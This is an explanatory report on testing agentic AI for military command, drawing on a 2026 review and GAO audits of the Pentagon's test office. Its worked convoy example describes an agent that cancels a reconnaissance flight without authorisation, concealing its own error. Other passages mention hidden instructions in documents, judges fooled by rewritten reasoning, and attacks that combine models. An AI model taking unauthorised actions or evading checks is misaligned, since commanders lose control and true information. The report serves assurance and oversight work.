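Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods could support a promise of rigorous testing for such agents. They went through 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 test practices. A practice counted only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. The researchers then worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, and interviewed a dozen experts. They ended up with eight assumptions:

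| What conventional tests assume | How an agent with memory and tools weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent makes its own plans, and two orders that look alike can have very different consequences |
| Testers know what inputs the system will get | The agent chooses what to look up, and a document it finds may contain hidden instructions |
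| The system's connections are fixed | The set of tools and other agents can grow after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Early differences carry through later steps, and memories of one trial can affect the next |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour while its version number stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities, and a sensible adjustment can look just like a misunderstanding of orders |
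| A part behaves in the whole system as it did alone | Agents send each other free text, and plans that are valid separately may conflict |
| A person can supervise the system and step in | The agent produces work faster than people can check it, and approval becomes routine |

Richard and colleagues ran no experiments for the review. They inferred most of these problems from how agents and test methods work, so the table lists places where tests could go wrong, not failures that anyone has measured in command systems. They also used only public documents, and classified programmes may have solved some of the problems.

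Some of the assumptions were already weak for simpler models. Testers can't reliably partition the inputs of an image classifier either, and a chatbot's answers vary from run to run. But an agent's errors can build up over a task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, it will complete a 40-step task correctly only 67% of the time. If it corrects half of its mistakes, the figure rises to 82%. These figures assume that errors at different steps are independent, but often they aren't, because one error can cause several later ones.

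Memory is the hardest problem because testers have no good way to handle it. If they wipe the agent's memory before each trial, the results are comparable but apply to an agent with no memories, while a fielded agent may have months of them. If they keep the memory, the agent changes somewhat over the trials. The military could wipe the memory of fielded agents too, but it often wants an agent because it remembers. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of nearby ships and aircraft through changes of watch. The officer coming on duty inherits an up-to-date picture but can't tell which parts are sightings and which are the agent's guesses.

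Richard and colleagues cite experimental evidence from other researchers that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. In the experiment, two models each complied with fewer than 3% of an attacker's harmful requests, but the attacker got harmful results 43% of the time by using them together. The experiment didn't involve a command system, but it gives testers good reason to attack the assembled system as well as each agent.

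### A right answer from wrong steps

Many tests of language models grade only the final answer. With agents this can hide serious faults. Suppose a brigade's staff ask an agent which of three routes a supply convoy should take. All three are passable, and the northern one is the shortest and safest, so it is the right answer. The agent recommends it and passes the test. Its log shows how it got there:

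1. The agent requested the latest reconnaissance report on each route. The report on the southern route failed to load, so it used a note in its memory that the southern bridge was down.
2. The note was wrong. Two days earlier the agent had seen no traffic on the bridge, guessed that it was down and stored the guess as a fact.
3. It ruled out the eastern route because it misread a bridge's weight limit of 60 tonnes as 16.
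4. It cancelled a reconnaissance flight over the southern bridge as unnecessary. Its tools allowed this, but no officer had authorised it.
5. It recommended the northern route, the only one left.

The agent never compared the three routes. It eliminated two by mistake and happened to be left with the best one. If a flood closed the northern road a week later, the agent would tell the staff that no route was open, although two were. The agent also made its mistake about the southern bridge harder to find, because the cancelled flight would have exposed it.

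Luck of this kind inflates scores whenever there are only a few possible answers. Suppose the agent reasons soundly in 240 of 300 trials and always gets those right, but in the other 60 it in effect picks one of the three routes at random. It will get about 20 of those 60 right, for a score of 260 out of 300, or 87%. One pass in 13 would come from bad reasoning. More trials of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the pass rate but wouldn't reveal the bad reasoning.

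To find it, testers have to grade the log as well as the answer. There are usually several good ways to do a task, so instead of requiring one particular sequence of steps, testers can write rules that any good sequence should satisfy. The convoy run, for example, would break rules requiring that every statement about a bridge rest on a report less than 12 hours old, that every number the agent uses match its source, and that the agent get an officer's approval before changing a flight.

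Rules won't cover every bad judgement, so testers may also want a model judge, like those that grade chatbots' answers. Richard and colleagues report that no judge did well on every type of task in the first benchmark of such judges with expert labels. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Testers should therefore base their rules more on what the agent did, such as which database it searched, than on its explanation. Richard and colleagues consider model judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system.

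Once a tester suspects a cause, replay can help confirm it. The tester records all the tools' responses during a run, then reruns the agent with the same responses and one thing changed. In the convoy example, the tester could close the northern road and run the agent several times with the false note in its memory and several times without it. If the agent rejects the southern route only when it has the note, the note is almost certainly the cause.

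All of this should happen in environments isolated from live systems, because Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations. The test range in the June memorandum could provide such an environment if it contains realistic copies of the databases and messaging systems that the agents will use.

### Claims that testers can still support

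Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe to use in command". They think narrower claims are possible if the methods behind them mature.

A programme can start by limiting the agent's role. For example, it might claim only that the agent gives sound advice on supply routes in one region, using a fixed list of data sources. Driverless taxi companies similarly limit their operating conditions. This is harder in war, because an enemy will try to create situations that the testers left out. Within the limited role, testers can make claims about the agent's steps, using rules like those for the convoy.

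They can also make claims about what the agent is unable to do. A separate program can check every tool call before it takes effect and block any that break a rule. It would have stopped the agent from cancelling the reconnaissance flight, whatever the agent's assessment of the bridge. This is run-time assurance, as on the X-62A, and it has the same weakness. The program can block an unauthorised order, but it can't recognise bad advice to a commander.

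Finally, testers can measure how much the agent varies from run to run, as they do with chatbots. If it recommends the northern route in 46 of 50 trials that start with the same model, tools and memory, but in only 30 of 50 in a later batch, that is strong evidence that something has changed. Variation can also hide the effects that testers want to measure. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, which found that the reported effects of seven were smaller than the ordinary difference between runs.

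The review assesses claims for seven of the eight assumptions and leaves out human supervision, which would need experiments with people. That is a large gap for Agent Network, because the department's main safeguard is having commanders make every decision. Suppose the system offers one option a minute and an officer needs four minutes to check it properly. One officer could check at most a quarter of the options, and the rest would go through without a proper check or wait in a queue. Keeping up would take four officers. A high approval rate wouldn't be evidence that officers were checking the options, because they approve nearly everything both when the advice is excellent and when they have stopped reading it. Testers could plant some wrong options and count how many the officers reject.

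### Evidence with an expiry date

Test evidence for a conventional system stays valid until somebody changes the system, but an agent can change without anyone touching it. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend setting conditions under which an agent's evidence expires, and making a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The evidence for the convoy agent might expire after 60 days, or earlier if the agent gets a new model, a new tool or a new area of operations. An expiry date does little without consequences, so the agent should then lose the role that the evidence supported until testers renew the evidence.

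Testers can check whether the agent has changed before the date arrives by keeping a frozen copy with the model, settings and memory it had at approval. They regularly give the copy a sample of the questions the fielded agent has received, with the same incoming reports, and compare the answers. Suppose the two disagree on 4% of questions at first, by chance. With 200 questions a week, testers would expect about eight disagreements. If they investigate whenever there are more than 15, chance alone will trigger an investigation in fewer than 1% of weeks. If the true rate of disagreement rises to 12%, they have about a 97% chance of noticing in the first week.

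A disagreement between the fielded agent and the copy from the last full test doesn't show which is right. The fielded agent may have remembered something true and useful, such as which reporting unit tends to exaggerate. People therefore have to read the cases where the answers differ, but 20 or so a week is manageable. The agent should always be compared with the tested copy, not with its own behaviour the week before, for the same reason that the FDA wants updates compared with the original device.

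Each new model needs a new baseline, so the testers repeat the full set of trials, freeze a new copy and start counting again. They also have to decide what to do with the old model's memories, which the new one may interpret differently. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from the FDA's change control plans, so that a programme could make certain changes under tests agreed in advance. They say that nobody has worked out how large a change should trigger a retest. Most of these methods have not yet been tried in military command.

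Replacing models quickly leaves little time to test them. Suppose a vendor releases a model every 90 days, the department puts each one into use 30 days after release, and a full test takes 60 days from release. Each model would then serve for 90 days, and commanders would use it for the first 30 without complete test results.

Staged fielding would reduce the risk without breaking the 30-day rule, because the rule doesn't specify which tasks a new model must take on. The department could make a model available for routine paperwork within 30 days. Meanwhile, staff would run it alongside the old model on planning tasks and compare the two. The new model would start advising commanders only after passing the full test, and at first on only a few kinds of decisions. The department would get most of the benefit of speed on tasks where mistakes do little harm. But this would work only if the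 department had enough testers to finish the later stages and commanders couldn't skip them.

### Who would do the testing?

Renewing evidence every few weeks takes more work than testing a system once, but the Pentagon has shrunk the office that oversees its operational tests. Congress created the office in 1983, after weapons such as the M16 rifle reached troops without adequate testing and failed in combat. The armed services run their own tests, and the office independently checks their plans and results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its civilian posts cut from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he called some of the office's functions redundant and expected to save $300 million a year.

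GAO audited the results in June 2026. By January the office was back to 45 posts. Its oversight list had shrunk from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but each post now covered nearly four programmes instead of about two. Some programmes had left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, rather than because of the cuts. Staff told the auditors that they had to oversee more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. Defense News reported that one of the two directorates the office closed had dealt with emerging technologies.

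Coverage is thinnest for programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track meant to get new equipment to troops sooner. In February 2026 the office's list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. Staff worried that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The cuts may not be the main reason for the low number, because the law doesn't explicitly put these programmes under the office. The figures cover weapons in general, not just those with AI. Defense News points out that the audit identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops.

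The department gave GAO technical comments on the June audit, and the office is analysing its staffing and workload. As of May, it had still not sent Congress a required report on the reorganisation's effects. The department has been more receptive to the 13 recommendations GAO made on testing policy in December 2025, agreeing with seven, partly agreeing with five and rejecting one. But two members of Congress wrote in a letter to Hegseth, released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), that the department had not acted on any of the recommendations by 12 August.

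Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By 31 July it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website, though the law still requires it to give Congress an unclassified version. In Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is reasonable for future reports but is a weak reason for hiding old ones, which anyone could have copied years ago. The watchdog group POGO found the files still on the department's site on 17 August, although the links were gone, and published copies.

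The Chief Digital and AI Office, which has to deliver new models within 30 days, must also ensure that the department uses AI responsibly. In October 2026 GAO reported that the office had problems with staffing and with coordination across the department. Since August 2025 the office has answered to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive test requirements.

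GAO recommended that the AI office address its staffing needs and decide who does what in the group that discusses responsible AI and how often the group meets. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations, which were not binding.
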